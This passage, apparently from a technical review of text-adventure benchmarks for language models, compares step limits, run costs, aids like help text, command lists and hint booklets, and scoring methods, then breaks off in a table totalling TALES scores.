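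The 500-step runs in TALES block the commands for saving, loading, restoring and undoing, so a player that dies or breaks something has to carry on from there. Allowing or blocking these commands is defensible, but allowing them rewards bold experimentation and learning from the results, while blocking them rewards avoiding irreversible mistakes and recovering from the others.

In the *Zork I* run described earlier, GPT-5.4 Pro died and lost 10 points, which made it impossible to get the map at the end of the game. Under TextQuests' rule, it could have gone back to a step before its death, but it would have had to play the later part of the game again.

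The harness also needs a rule for players that give up. One of the DeepSeek models in Affine Layer's test had no sword when it met the troll, attacked it with a lantern, tried to order its own character to die, and finally typed "quit", which ended the run after 32 actions. Affine Layer also stopped any run where the model typed the same command ten times in a row, to save money. When Cui and colleagues compare scores at different step limits, they carry forward the best score from any run that ended before the later limits. Otherwise, a model that finished a game quickly would have no score at step 300.

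### From 100 steps to 1,000

Cui and colleagues think the 100 steps of the main TALES test are enough for a model to explore, make mistakes and correct them in the easier games, but too few for a random player to succeed by luck. On Jericho, they treat the 100-step test as a first measurement to identify which models are worth testing for longer.

To show what score is possible within each step limit, they list how much of each Jericho game's score its walkthrough has earned after a given number of steps. The table gives the averages over the 54 games, alongside the scores of the two newest models. All figures are percentages of the maximum score.

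| Steps | Walkthrough | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31.4 | – | – |
| 100 | 58.2 | 24.9 | 20.0 |
| 200 | 74.8 | 42–46 | – |
| 300 | 86.4 | 53–57 | – |
| 400 | 94.3 | 61–65 | – |
| 500 | 95.8 | 66.9 | 57.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.7 | – | – |

The ranges for Astra follow from Cui and colleagues' statement that it trailed the walkthrough by 29 to 33 points at every limit from 100 to 500 steps. The walkthrough column isn't a strict upper limit, because Astra scored 100% in all five runs of *Lost Pig*, where the walkthrough never gets beyond 85.7%.

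A 100-step limit is too low to show most of what Astra and Opus 5.5 can do. Between steps 100 and 500, Astra's score rose by 42 points and Opus 5.5's by 37, which doubled Astra's lead from 4.9 points to 9.9. Astra earned full marks in every run on 18 games, and Opus 5.5 did so on 10.

The ranking of the models also varies from game to game. In *Hunter, in Darkness*, a cave adventure whose walkthrough earns no points in its first 50 steps and all of them by step 100, Astra averaged 100% and Opus 5.5 averaged 20%. In *Zork I*, Opus 5.5 earned all 350 points in each of its five runs with no guide in the prompt, while Astra averaged 85.7%.

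Cui and colleagues attribute Astra's advantage over earlier models mainly to its ability to recover from setbacks. Earlier models would start a sensible sequence of moves but wander unproductively after the first death or surprise, whereas Astra got back on course and finished the sequence. A run that ends at step 100 often stops before this ability can make much difference.

Astra still missed a third of the points after 500 steps, but Cui and colleagues argue that the step limit is not the cause. In 29 of the 54 games, none of Astra's five runs reached the maximum score. In 21 of those 29, the walkthrough reaches it within 500 steps, and these 21 games account for 76% of Astra's gap to the walkthrough. In *Sorcerer*, for example, the walkthrough finishes within 300 steps, while Astra averaged 10.0% after 500.

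This argument shows that 500 steps are enough for a player who already knows the solution. A player who has to find it also needs steps for exploring and for failed attempts, which the walkthrough leaves out. Some of the missing points might therefore come with more steps. A score of 10% in *Sorcerer* after 500 steps suggests that the player is stuck, but Astra's average over all the games was still rising between steps 400 and 500. Running Astra for 1,000 steps would help show whether the limit lowered its scores.

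Older models gained much less from longer runs. Cui and colleagues ran o3 and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one with reasoning and one without, for 1,000 steps of *Zork I* with the full history in context. o3's score rose from 13.3% in the ordinary 100-step test to 20.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 15.3% with reasoning and 16.9% without. The version without reasoning began typing "quit" repeatedly after step 479, which largely wasted the second half of its run. None of the three scored as high in 1,000 steps as the walkthrough does in 100 (29.1%).

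Cui and colleagues took this as evidence that 100 steps were enough to judge the models of the time. That was reasonable for o3, which gained only 7.6 points from 900 extra steps. But 100 steps are no longer enough for the strongest models, such as Opus 5.5, which played five complete games of *Zork I*.

The change seems to have begun with the generation in between. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played once with a limit of 300 steps instead of 100. Some of the stronger ones gained up to 16.4% on Jericho, apparently in percentage points, but most of the runs that had stalled by step 100 would have gained little from continuing. Scores on the easier collections hardly changed, because the strong models were already near the maximum and the weak ones remained stuck. A model's behavior in its first 100 steps is a good indication of whether it will benefit from more.

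Phan and colleagues chose a limit of 500 steps for TextQuests after running five models for 800. Without hints, the extra 300 steps raised GPT-5's progress from 37.8% to 41.2%, o3's from 30.9% to 35.7%, and GPT-5 mini's, the largest gain, from 15.9% to 21.1%. The researchers called the improvement minimal, which is fair for GPT-5 but less so for GPT-5 mini, whose progress grew by a third. All five models date from 2025, and a limit that was long enough for them may be too short for models like Astra.

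### What the extra steps cost

If the harness sends the whole record every time, the cost of a run grows much faster than its length. Suppose that each step adds *t* tokens to the record. At step 1 the model reads *t* tokens, at step 2 it reads 2*t*, and so on, so over a run of *n* steps it reads

*t* + 2*t* + … + *nt* = *t* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens in total. With five times as many steps, the model reads about 25 times as much.

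In TextQuests, o3 without hints read 471 million tokens over the 25 games, or 18.8 million per game. The formula gives the same number for 500 steps if each step adds 150 tokens. At that rate, a run of 100 steps would need about 0.76 million.

Caching makes this affordable because the record at each step begins with the whole record from the step before, so the provider can store the processed beginning and reuse it at a lower price. Of o3's 471 million tokens, 450 million came from the cache. A harness that drops the oldest steps to save space loses much of this saving, because the beginning of the input then changes at every step.

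The model's output also adds to the cost. o3 wrote about 10 million tokens in the same 25 games, roughly 800 per command, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, wrote 0.7 million. Affine Layer paid $22.76 per hundred actions for o3-pro, which took 68 seconds per action. o3-pro's single game of *Zork I* lasted 348 actions and earned 222 points. It cost about $79 and took more than six hours.

A complete Jericho test with five runs of 500 steps per game takes up to 135,000 commands. At o3-pro's price in Affine Layer's test, that would cost about $31,000 for one model. This is a rough estimate, since Affine Layer's input included a guide and a map, and most models are cheaper than o3-pro. Still, Cui and colleagues estimate that the runs behind TALES cost about $20,000 in total at list prices, and nearly all of those runs stopped at 100 steps.

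Researchers can save money by extending only the promising runs. TALES can replay the commands of a finished run and return control to the model at the last step. The replay costs almost nothing because it doesn't call the language model. The model then reads the record of the earlier steps and keeps playing, so a researcher who stopped a run at 100 steps can extend it to 500 without paying for the first 100 again.

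## What to tell the player about commands: the help command, command lists and hints

At the start of a game, a model can only know which commands the parser accepts from its training and the prompt. Researchers have told models about commands in very different ways, which the table orders roughly by how much information they provide.

| Aid | What the player learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only that it is playing a game | The basic prompt in *Playing With AI* |
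| A suggestion to type "help" | That the game may explain its commands | TALES |
| The help text, placed in the prompt | The command forms the parser accepts | BALROG |
| A manual | Command forms, the aim of the game and general advice | The advanced prompt in *Playing With AI* |
| A list of admissible actions | Every command that would work at this moment | ChatGPT's *Zork I* games, run by Tsai and colleagues |
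| A hint booklet | How to solve the puzzles | TextQuests, in the mode with clues |

The order of the last two could be reversed in some games. A list of admissible actions often includes the command that solves a puzzle, though unmarked, while a hint booklet explains the solution but may leave the player to work out the exact command.

### What "help" returns

The standard TALES prompt is three sentences long. It gives the player the goal of finishing with the highest score, an instruction to reply with a single short phrase such as "get lamp", and a suggestion to try "help" when stuck. That suggestion is more useful in some games than in others.

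In TextWorld, "help" prints the command templates. In TextWorldExpress, it only repeats the objective, so a stuck model that follows a suggestion to type "help" uses up a step and gains no information. The help text in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld is more useful. Cui and colleagues found that a model in training did better in both when its prompt included that text.

In the Jericho games, the reply to `help` is whatever the game's author wrote. It may be an explanation of the parser or a joke, and games whose authors didn't include the command will reject it. Some games also have built-in hints, which can reveal far more than how to phrase a command. Cui and colleagues disabled the hints in *Break-In*, a little-documented game outside TALES, before having GPT-6 Astra play it.

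### What one help step costs and saves

A player who knows the commands needs eight steps to earn all five points in the earlier one-room cooking game with the diced, roasted bell pepper. TALES allows 100 steps.

Suppose the recipe asks the player to roast the pepper, but the parser rejects "roast bell pepper" and accepts only "cook bell pepper with oven". A player who finds the right form after three rejected attempts finishes in eleven steps. A player who types "help" first and sees the template "cook ... with ..." finishes in nine. Both score 100%, because TALES gives no credit for speed.

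If the player never finds the right form, it picks up and dices the pepper, for 2 points out of 5, and is then stuck for the rest of the run. One help step would raise its score by 60 percentage points. The help command therefore helps only a player that wouldn't have found the wording anyway, but trying it in a short cooking game takes only one step.

Help has limits too. A player who types "cook bell pepper with stove" has used a listed form correctly and still lost the game.

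Each step matters more to the score in Jericho. Between steps 50 and 100, the average walkthrough gains about half a percentage point per step, so typing "help" once lowers a perfect player's score by about that much, which is less than the usual variation between runs. Typing it ten times would lower the score by about five points, more than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at 100 steps.

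### Do models ask for help?

There doesn't seem to be a published count of how often models type "help", but two sets of results suggest that small models make poor use of it.

*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested several small and medium-sized open models on TALES, comparing its own method for making agents explore with five ordinary prompts, all of which suggested "help" for a player that was stuck. Llama 3.1 8B was stuck most of the time. With the plainest prompt, it repeated a command after the same observation 612 times over the ten TextWorld games, and only 3 of those repeats (0.5%) were followed by a new state within three steps. With the most successful of the five prompts, which asked the model to reason before acting, the figure was 24 out of 673 (3.6%). In ALFWorld, the model repeated commands 811 times with the plainest prompt and never reached a new state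 within three steps of a repeat.

These figures also put a rough limit on how often the model can have asked for help. Elsewhere in their analysis, Gurjar and colleagues treat the game's observation as its state. If they did so here too, the help text would have counted as a new state the first time it appeared, so a model that responded to a loop by typing "help" for the first time would have counted as recovering. With the plain prompt, that can have happened at most three times in TextWorld. Either the model almost never asked for help, or it had already asked and was repeating itself. We can't tell which from the figures, and "help" may even have been one of the commands it was repeating.

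The wording of the suggestion may be part of the problem, because "when stuck" requires the model to detect that it is stuck, and a looping model fails to do that. Nobody appears to have tested telling the model to type "help" as its first command instead.

The missing count would be easy to make from the 47,022 trajectories that Cui and colleagues have published. Where a game's licence prevents them from releasing full transcripts, they release the list of commands. From these, a researcher could find the step at which each model first typed "help", how often it immediately typed it again, and whether its rejected commands became rarer afterwards.

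### What a list of admissible actions contains

In the human-written games, Jericho finds the admissible actions by trial, as described earlier. This is feasible because it fills the templates only with objects at hand. If all 237 templates in *Zork I* had two blanks and any of its 697 words could fill them, there would be 237 × 697², or about 115 million, commands to try at every step. With ten objects at hand, there are at most 237 × 10 × 9, or about 21,000. The real number is lower because many templates have one blank or none.

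In the kitchen of *Zork I*, Tsai and colleagues gave ChatGPT a list of sixteen commands. Three are exits ("east", "west" and "up"), nine put things down or on the table, and the others are "jump", "open bottle", "open sack" and "close window". The list has no commands for looking at or reading anything, because those commands don't change the game world. A player who chooses only from such lists never reads the leaflet or examines an object, and may miss a clue to a later puzzle.

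The list can also reveal secrets. Pushing aside the rug in the next room changes the game world, so that command very likely appears on the list there, and a player could find the trap door just by trying each option.

A model may not use the list it is given. When shown these sixteen options, ChatGPT replied that there seemed to be no valid move to select and asked for a new one.

### Five prompts for one small model

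Cui and colleagues measured how much these aids matter by running Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on TextWorld with five prompts. One was the standard TALES prompt, and the other four contained the kinds of information found in the prompts of BALROG, the test suite AgentBoard, the exploration method IGE, and verl-agent, a framework for training agents. Some of these include facts about how the world works, such as that the player can cook only in the kitchen.

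| Prompt | Command templates | Facts about the world | Admissible actions | Score on TextWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALES | No | No | No | 18 |
| BALROG | Yes | Yes | No | 28 |
| IGE | Yes | Yes | No | 28 |
| AgentBoard | Yes | No | No | 32 |
| verl-agent | No | No | Yes | 39 |

With templates in the prompt, the model scored 10 to 14 points higher than with the TALES prompt. With admissible actions, it scored more than twice as high. The facts about the world don't seem to have helped, since the prompt with templates alone scored highest of the three with templates. That is surprising, because using the wrong appliance loses a cooking game. But the gap is only 4 points over ten games, so it could easily be chance, and the prompts probably differ in other ways.

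Under the TALES prompt, Qwen3-8B could have gotten the same templates by typing "help" once, using 1 of its 100 steps. If it had done so at the start and used what it read, its score should have been close to 30%. The gain from templates therefore measures how poorly the model looks for information as much as how useful the information is.

Comparisons across research groups are much less reliable than this one. In the latest TALES results, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.7% on TextWorld. Gurjar and colleagues had the same model play the TextWorld part of TALES with a very similar short prompt, which also suggested "help", and it scored 40.7%. This unintended 11-point difference is about as large as the effect of adding templates.

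### Training with a command list

Cui and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, to see whether the aids matter when a model can practise. They compared training with no aid, with the help text in the prompt, and with the admissible actions. They ran each version three times in each of TextWorld, TextWorldExpress, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, with playthroughs of up to 50 steps. The model practised on games outside the TALES test set and was then tested on the games in it. They left out Jericho because the model could hardly cope with ScienceWorld.

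The help text improved results everywhere except in TextWorldExpress, where it contains only the objective. Listing the admissible actions led to very large gains in TextWorldExpress and ALFWorld but no comparable gain in TextWorld, and it made results in ScienceWorld worse. The aids raised success rates by up to 60%.

Cui and colleagues attribute the uneven effect of command lists to their contents. In TextWorld and ScienceWorld, some admissible commands, such as "cook bell pepper with stove", can make the game unwinnable, and nothing on the list marks them as harmful. ScienceWorld's lists also grow very long as the number of objects rises, which fills the model's input with useless options and slows it down. Training there took about 54 hours with lists and 22 hours without them.

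Another possible explanation is how strict the parsers are. Lists helped most in TextWorldExpress and ALFWorld, the only two of the four whose parsers reject phrases close to the right one. ALFWorld doesn't even tell the player that the wording was the problem. A list helps a lot when the player can't easily find the exact wording by trial. The parsers in TextWorld and ScienceWorld are more forgiving and give more specific error messages, so a list adds less.

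That doesn't explain why admissible actions more than doubled the untrained model's score on TextWorld. The results may differ because the test of five prompts used the score, which gives credit for each ingredient taken or cut, while the training results are success rates. A list makes the early points easy to earn, but it doesn't stop the player from ruining the recipe, for example by frying the pepper.

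Cui and colleagues conclude from these results that researchers should avoid training with admissible actions, because the model comes to rely on them and fails to generalise. The uneven gains are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. A more direct test would be to train a model with the list of admissible actions and then evaluate it without the list.

### A manual for Zork I

Berry Gerrits of the University of Twente tested a different aid in *Playing With AI*, published in February 2026. He had chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google play *Zork I* in six configurations, some with extended reasoning. He ran each configuration five times with a basic prompt and five times with an advanced one. Gerrits reports 40 runs in total, although six configurations with ten runs each make 60.

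The basic prompt contained the game's name and instructions to reply with only a command and not to use "restart". The model could answer "I give up" if it thought it was completely stuck. The advanced prompt added a summary of the original manual. It listed the compass directions, the main verbs, the forms for fighting and talking to characters, and shortcuts such as "again". It explained that the parser reads only the first six letters of a word and that the goal was to put treasures in the trophy case. It also included warnings about the thief and the grues and a suggestion to open the mailbox first. A run ended when the model finished the game, died, gave up or reached 500 moves.

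The manual made no visible difference. The best configurations, which used Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75 of 350 points, and the average across all the chatbots was below 10% of the maximum. Gerrits had expected the detailed instructions to help, as he thinks they would help a person.

One likely reason is that the manual contained little that was new to the chatbots. *Zork I* is among the most written-about games of its kind, and its commands are ordinary ones like "take" and "go north". The manual also doesn't explain how to get past the obstacles that stop players, such as the troll and the maze.

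The design may also have hidden a small benefit. *Zork I* normally revives a player who dies, but here death ended the run, so each score depended heavily on how long the model survived its fights, which are partly luck. Five runs are too few to average that out, as Gerrits acknowledges. The chatbots could also access earlier chats, so a model with the basic prompt may have drawn on a chat that contained the manual, which would have made the two conditions more alike.

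### Hint booklets

Infocom sold hint booklets called InvisiClues for its games, with increasingly explicit hints for each puzzle. TextQuests gives the model the most help in its mode with clues, which puts the entire booklet in the prompt from the start.

The hints vary widely in how directly they help. For the control panel at the dam in *Zork I*, they explain that the bolt turns, that turning it takes a wrench, and that the player must activate the panel first. For a locked gate in *Wishbringer*, they explain that the gravedigger has the only key and is nowhere to be found, so the player should leave by another gate. In both cases the model still has to recognise the right moment and find the objects.

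Even the mode without clues gives the agent some help. Infocom's games came with printed extras, known as feelies, and some puzzles can't be solved without them. Phan and colleagues put the text of these extras in the prompt in both modes, along with the game's name and maximum score.

They measured game progress, the share of checkpoints on the way to the ending that a player has passed. These are some of the results after 500 steps, with one run per game in each mode:

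| Model | Progress without clues (%) | Progress with clues (%) | Gain (points) | Games completed with clues (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 71.2 | 33.4 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 34.1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 37.4 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8 | 37.5 | 14.7 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4 | 32.2 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.3 | 13.4 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8 | 7.7 | 2.9 | 0 |

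No model completed any game without clues. With clues, GPT-5 almost doubled its progress but finished only 5 of the 25 games, and 300 more steps raised its progress only to 75.1%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably get further with or without clues.

In the middle of the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 mini scored within a point of one another without clues, but with clues Gemini was more than 20 points ahead of the other two. Using a clue booklet is a separate skill. The model has to search a long document, match a hint to its situation, and carry out the steps that the hint leaves out. Weak models fail at this even with the solution in their prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 1.1 points with clues, which could be chance with only one run per game.

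In *EscapeBench* (2024), a set of text-based escape games, an agent that gets stuck receives a hint that names both the next place to go and the action to take there. Human annotators wrote the solutions, and each hint stays in view until the agent has followed it. Because hints can lead an agent through the whole game, the number it needs is more informative than whether it escapes.

### Why the gains differ so much

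An aid can raise a player's score only if it gives the player information it lacks. In the TextWorld test, Qwen3-8B often didn't know or couldn't find the right command, so templates and lists helped a lot. Stronger models don't have that problem. GPT-5.4 scored 100% on the same games with only the suggestion to type "help".

Strong models have little trouble with wording even in the human-written games. Cui and colleagues found that Jericho's parser rejected 6.9% of commands from models that reasoned before acting and 9.7% from models that didn't. Perfect knowledge of the command forms would have saved these models about seven to ten steps in a run of 100. They lost far more by wandering through places they had already explored and failing to work out the puzzles, and knowing the command forms wouldn't help with either.

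This fits the results on *Zork I* and TextQuests. The manual in Gerrits's study mostly told capable chatbots how to phrase commands. The booklets in TextQuests gave the models solutions they lacked, and the gains were largest for the models best able to apply them. But the two studies differ in their models, measures and rules on dying, so their results don't allow a direct comparison of manuals with booklets. Nobody seems to have run the same models on the same games with each aid in turn.

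### Do command lists belong in a fair test?

Cui and colleagues argue against putting either templates or admissible actions in the prompt. They class admissible actions as privileged information, which no player can get from inside the game. They class templates and facts about the world as domain information, which a player can discover by typing "help" or by experimenting. They object to supplying domain information too, because discovering it is one of the hardest parts of the game and part of what they want to measure.

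The competition organisers' monkey-and-bananas argument also opposes tests that come with a list of legal moves. Lists make scores from different suites impossible to compare, as the five prompts show, and Cui and colleagues warn that they can help weak models so much that these seem close to the best ones.

However, Infocom's customers had a manual. A model tested without one faces a harder task than the original players did, and part of the extra difficulty comes from the limits of an old parser. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can plan learns little from watching it guess verbs.

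*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which tests whether models can work out hidden rules, lists all nine commands in its prompt, including "go", "buy", "defeat" and "rescue", with a line of explanation for each. The prompt also includes a warning that the rules given may be incomplete and that the player must infer some requirements from example games. Because the model is given the commands, a failure is much more likely to come from the hidden rules.

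How much to worry about weak models catching up also depends on the type of aid. A list of admissible actions does part of the player's work, so it can be expected to help weak players most. A booklet gives the player more information to use, and in TextQuests the booklets widened the gaps between models.

The case against listing admissible actions is stronger than the case against supplying command templates, because the list comes from the game's hidden state and can reveal secrets such as the trap door under the rug. A player can get the templates in one step with the help command, so a test that supplies them only loses the ability to measure whether the model would have asked. That matters in a test of how models explore an unfamiliar system, so the templates should stay out of the prompt there. A test of planning can reasonably include them.

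Cui and colleagues mainly ask for better documentation of such aids and don't want to forbid them. It is easy to document them poorly. For example, a TextWorld prompt in *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) tells the agent to prefer admissible commands "when provided" and otherwise to issue a valid command of its own. This covers two quite different tests, and a reader who sees only the prompt can't tell which one produced a score. Running both is easy, at least in TextWorld, because its code keeps command templates and admissible commands in separate fields, so a harness can give the agent either, both or neither.

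## Turning play into a score: final points, best points, checkpoints and averages

The harness records every command, every observation and, in most games, the score after each step. Researchers reduce this record to a number in several ways, and the choice of method can change which of two players ranks higher.

In the formulas below, *s*ₜ is the game's score after step *t*, *s*₀ is the score before the first command, *n* is the last step of the run and *M* is the game's maximum score.

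| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | *s*ₙ | The points the player holds when the run ends |
| Best score so far | max(*s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) | The most points the player held at any step |
| Normalised score | 100 × points ÷ *M* | The final or best score as a percentage of the maximum |
| Completion rate | 100 × completed runs ÷ all runs | How often the player finishes the game |
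| Game progress | 100 × max(*c*₀, *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ) ÷ *C* | The largest share of the game's *C* checkpoints passed at any step, where *c*ₜ is the number passed after step *t* |
| Achievement score | 100 × *a* ÷ *A* | The share of *A* listed events that the player brings about within the step limit |

### Final score and best score

Final and best scores differ only in games that take points away. *Zork I* deducts 10 points for a death. Here is an invented run of 100 steps:

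| Step | Event | Score | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | The player climbs into the kitchen | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | It goes down through the trap door | 35 | 35 |
| 22 | It takes the painting | 39 | 39 |
| 41 | The troll kills it, and the game revives it in the forest | 29 | 39 |
| 100 | The run reaches the step limit | 29 | 39 |

The final score is 29 points out of 350, or 8.3%, and the best score is 39 points, or 11.1%. Suppose another player also reaches the cellar, then walks back and forth there until step 100. It never dies, so its final and best scores are both 35 points, or 10.0%. The second player has the higher final score, but the player that found the painting has the higher best score.

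TALES uses the best score so far, which suits a test of how far a model can get and keeps a late mishap from lowering the result of a good run. In the GPT-5.4 Pro run described earlier, the best score was 97.1% of the maximum, while the score after the restart was 4.3%. Because the best score never falls during a run, raising the step limit can't lower it.

However, the best score can give credit for a position the player no longer holds. In the invented run, the player lost the painting when it died, and its best score would be the same if it had died five more times. A model that rushes for early points and then gets killed does as well on this measure as one that collects the same points and survives. The harness already records the score at every step, so a report can give both the best and final scores. A large gap between them suggests deaths or restarts.

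### From points to percentages

Raw points can't be meaningfully added across games because the maximum varies so much. *Zork I* has 350 points, *Zork III* has 7 and *9:05* has 1. A player with 35 points in *Zork I* and the single point in *9:05* has earned 36 of 351 points, or 10.3%, so finishing *9:05* barely raises the total. Normalising each score by the game's maximum first gives 10% and 100%, for an average of 55%.

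Normalised scores hide how few points some games award. Cui and colleagues report that after 100 steps of *Zork III*, Claude Fable 5 had scored 57.1% and Claude Opus 5 42.9%. The difference is a single point, and Fable 5 played the game only once.

Some games also start above zero. *Colossal Cave Adventure* gives the player 36 of its 350 points before the first command, so a player that does nothing scores 10.3%. An evaluator can remove the free points by calculating

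100 × (*s* − *s*₀) ÷ (*M* − *s*₀).

A player with 100 points then scores 20.4% instead of 28.6%. If TALES counts the free points in this one game, they would add about 0.2 percentage points to every model's average across the 54 Jericho games. That is negligible for a strong model, but the weakest models average only 0.3% on Jericho, so most of their score might come from these free points.

### The case for and against in-game points

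Game designers choose points to entertain players, so a score can be a poor guide to how close a player is to the end. Phan and colleagues argue that many Infocom games award points to encourage exploration or replay. A player who explores thoroughly can therefore outscore one who heads straight for the ending. They cite *The Witness*, a detective game with as many as 30 endings, where a single total can't measure how much of the story a player has finished. A player can complete *The Witness* or *Moonmist* without earning the maximum score.

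Jericho's walkthroughs have the same problem. In *Balances*, *Lost Pig*, *Monsters of Murdac* and *Yomomma*, the walkthrough never reaches the maximum score. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both averaged 97.1% on *Yomomma* after 500 steps, the same score the walkthrough earns. A reader who saw only the 97.1% might assume that the models had missed something the walkthrough did.

Points can also come in bursts. In *Monsters of Murdac*, the walkthrough has 18% of the points after 100 steps and still 18% after 200, so a player could make a hundred perfect moves without any change in its score. The walkthrough then reaches 48% at step 300 and 99.6% at step 400.

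In-game points come with the game, so nobody has to label anything or judge the play. Cui and colleagues defend them by arguing that each game's scoring rules mark significant milestones in solving it, which is clearly true of the treasures in *Zork I*. The points also allow comparisons with the older work on trained agents that Osborne and colleagues survey.

The faults matter more when someone reads a score as the share of a game that a model can solve than when they compare models on the same games, where every model faces the same scoring rules. Even in those comparisons, though, points favour a model that explores thoroughly over one that finishes quickly.

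### Completion rate

Completion rate counts only finished games, so it avoids the question of what points mean. ALFWorld uses this measure, giving a reward only when the chore is done. OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 53 of 60 runs there, or 88.3%.

In hard games, completion rate leaves out most of what happened. In the comparison described earlier between models that reason before acting and models that don't, each group played 1,350 runs of the Jericho games. The reasoning models completed 3.6% of their runs, or about 49, and the others completed 0.4%, or about 5. The reasoning models' completion rate was nine times as high, but their average score was only 1.6 times as high. The completion rates depend on so few finished games, probably the short ones, that they are a poor measure of play in the other games.

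Without clues, all 22 models in TextQuests had a completion rate of zero, so that measure can't rank them, even though their game progress ranged from 4.8% to 37.8%.

An evaluator also has to decide what counts as finishing. A player that reaches an ending of *Moonmist* without the full score has completed the story, but a test that requires the maximum score would count the run as a failure. In the GPT-5.4 Pro run, by contrast, the model put all 19 treasures in the case but did not reach an ending.

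### Checkpoints on the way to the ending

Phan and colleagues designed a metric called game progress to replace in-game points. They labelled checkpoints in each of the 25 games, marking the puzzles and other milestones that a player has to pass to finish. A player's score for the suite is the plain average of their progress across the games.

Suppose a game has 20 checkpoints. A player passes 8 of them, makes a mistake, goes back to an earlier save where it had passed 6, and stays stuck until the step limit. Its progress is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Taking the maximum matters in TextQuests because the harness lets the player return to any earlier step, and a measure based on the final position would penalize players for doing so.

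Checkpoints give a steadier signal than points along a walkthrough. Under checkpoint scoring, a player that finishes *The Witness* gets 100% even if it missed some points, and side trips to explore don't raise the score.

Labelling checkpoints is laborious because somebody who knows the game well has to decide which events are essential and make sure the software can detect them. Jericho would require labelling more than twice as many games as TextQuests has, many of them obscure. Readers also can't easily check the labeller's judgement, whereas the points in a published game are the same for everyone.

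Checkpoints can also favor one route through a game. If a puzzle has two solutions and the checkpoint detects only one, a player that finds the other gets no credit. Using only events that every successful player must pass reduces this risk, but a game with 30 endings may have few of them. When checkpoints have equal weights, picking up an object in plain sight can count as much as solving the hardest puzzle, so moving from 20% to 30% may be much easier than moving from 60% to 70%.

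Game progress and normalised score are both percentages, which makes them easy to confuse. GPT-5 reached 37.8% progress in TextQuests without clues and scored 17.2% on Jericho in TALES. The TextQuests run was five times as long, allowed the model to go back, and used a partly different set of games, so the two figures don't show that checkpoints give higher percentages than points.

### Achievements within a step limit

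Entropic Thoughts' *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures* describes a simpler kind of checkpoint. The evaluator lists events that a player might bring about early in a game and pairs each with text that the game prints when it happens. A script searches the observations for that text. The model isn't told about the list and just plays the game.

For *9:05*, the step limit is 40 and the published list has 13 achievements. They include answering the phone, getting out of bed, taking off the dirty clothes and the watch, showering, putting on clean clothes, unlocking the car and using a card in a slot at the end. The script records that the player answered the phone when the game prints "Click." and that the player unlocked the car when it prints "Unlocked." A player that earned five of the 13 would score 38%.

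Since the game's own score stays at zero until the end, a player that never got out of bed would score the same as one that had dressed and driven off. When scored by achievements, 17 models ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to 86% for Grok 4 on this game. Achievements also work for games whose scores Jericho can't track. Four of the seven games that Entropic Thoughts tested are outside the Jericho collection in TALES.

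The achievement list needs careful design when a game branches early. A player can't follow every branch within the limit, so the list has to cover several of them, and a perfect score may be impossible. If one branch contains more achievements than the others, a model that takes it scores higher by luck. For this reason, Entropic Thoughts uses the results to compare models, not to measure how well any of them plays.

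The evaluator also has to decide which commands count toward the limit. Entropic Thoughts considered not counting rejected commands or examining objects, because stronger models examine more things and it seemed odd to penalise them for it. The final rule counts every command. Examining objects is probably part of how strong models get further, and typing valid commands is part of the skill under test.

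Wasted moves matter a lot under such a tight limit. Claude 4 Opus mistakenly drove back for a wallet it was already carrying. It scored 73%, against 80% for the smaller Claude 4 Sonnet, a gap of about one achievement. The comparison also favoured Sonnet because Entropic Thoughts had tuned the prompt by watching Sonnet play *9:05*.

The published achievement list for *9:05* has 13 items, but the script probably used a longer list for most models. Nearly all the percentages match fractions of 15, such as 13/15 for 86% and 12/15 for 80%, and none of the highest ones match fractions of 13. Claude 3.5 Haiku's 38% does match 5/13, so the list may have changed between runs. Achievement scores depend entirely on the list, so evaluators need to publish the exact version they used.

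Like checkpoints, the method requires someone who has played the game. Entropic Thoughts cites the work of writing lists as the main obstacle to testing more games, ahead of the roughly $34 spent on running the models. Matching text can also go wrong if the game prints the same words for another reason.

### Averaging games of different difficulty

A suite needs a single figure for many games, and a plain average treats 40% in an easy game like 40% in a hard one. Entropic Thoughts tried to correct for this with a linear regression, which fits the equation

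score of model *m* on game *g* = baseline + *α*ₘ + *β*_g.

Here *β*_g measures how easy the game is, and *α*ₘ measures how good the model is after adjusting for how easy the games are. The baseline is GPT-5 Chat playing *9:05*. Claude 4 Opus got a coefficient of +0.09, so it scored about 9 percentage points higher than GPT-5 Chat with the games held equal.

When every model plays every game, however, this regression matches a plain average. Opus scored 73%, 30%, 60% and 46% on the four games, an average of 52.25%. GPT-5 Chat scored 73%, 15%, 53% and 33%, an average of 43.5%. The difference is 8.75 percentage points, or about 0.09 as a fraction. The adjustment changes the result only when some models have skipped some games. It is useful then because a plain average would favor a model that played only the easy games.

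### Two ways to total TALES

The same question arises on a larger scale in TALES, whose published total counts each of the 122 tasks equally. For Claude Opus 5, the calculation is

(10 × 100 + 16 × 96.8 + 12 × 100 + 30 × 95.0 + 54 × 22.2) ÷ 122 = 63.9.

An equally simple alternative is to average the five collections:

(100 + 96.8 + 100 + 95.0 + 22.2) ÷ 5 = 82.8.

The model's play is identical in both cases. The 19-point difference comes almost entirely from Jericho, which has 44.3% of the weight when every task counts equally and 20% when every collection does. The table shows how many points each collection contributes to each total.

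| Collection | Tasks | Opus 5's score (%) | Points, equal weight per task | Points, equal weight per collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
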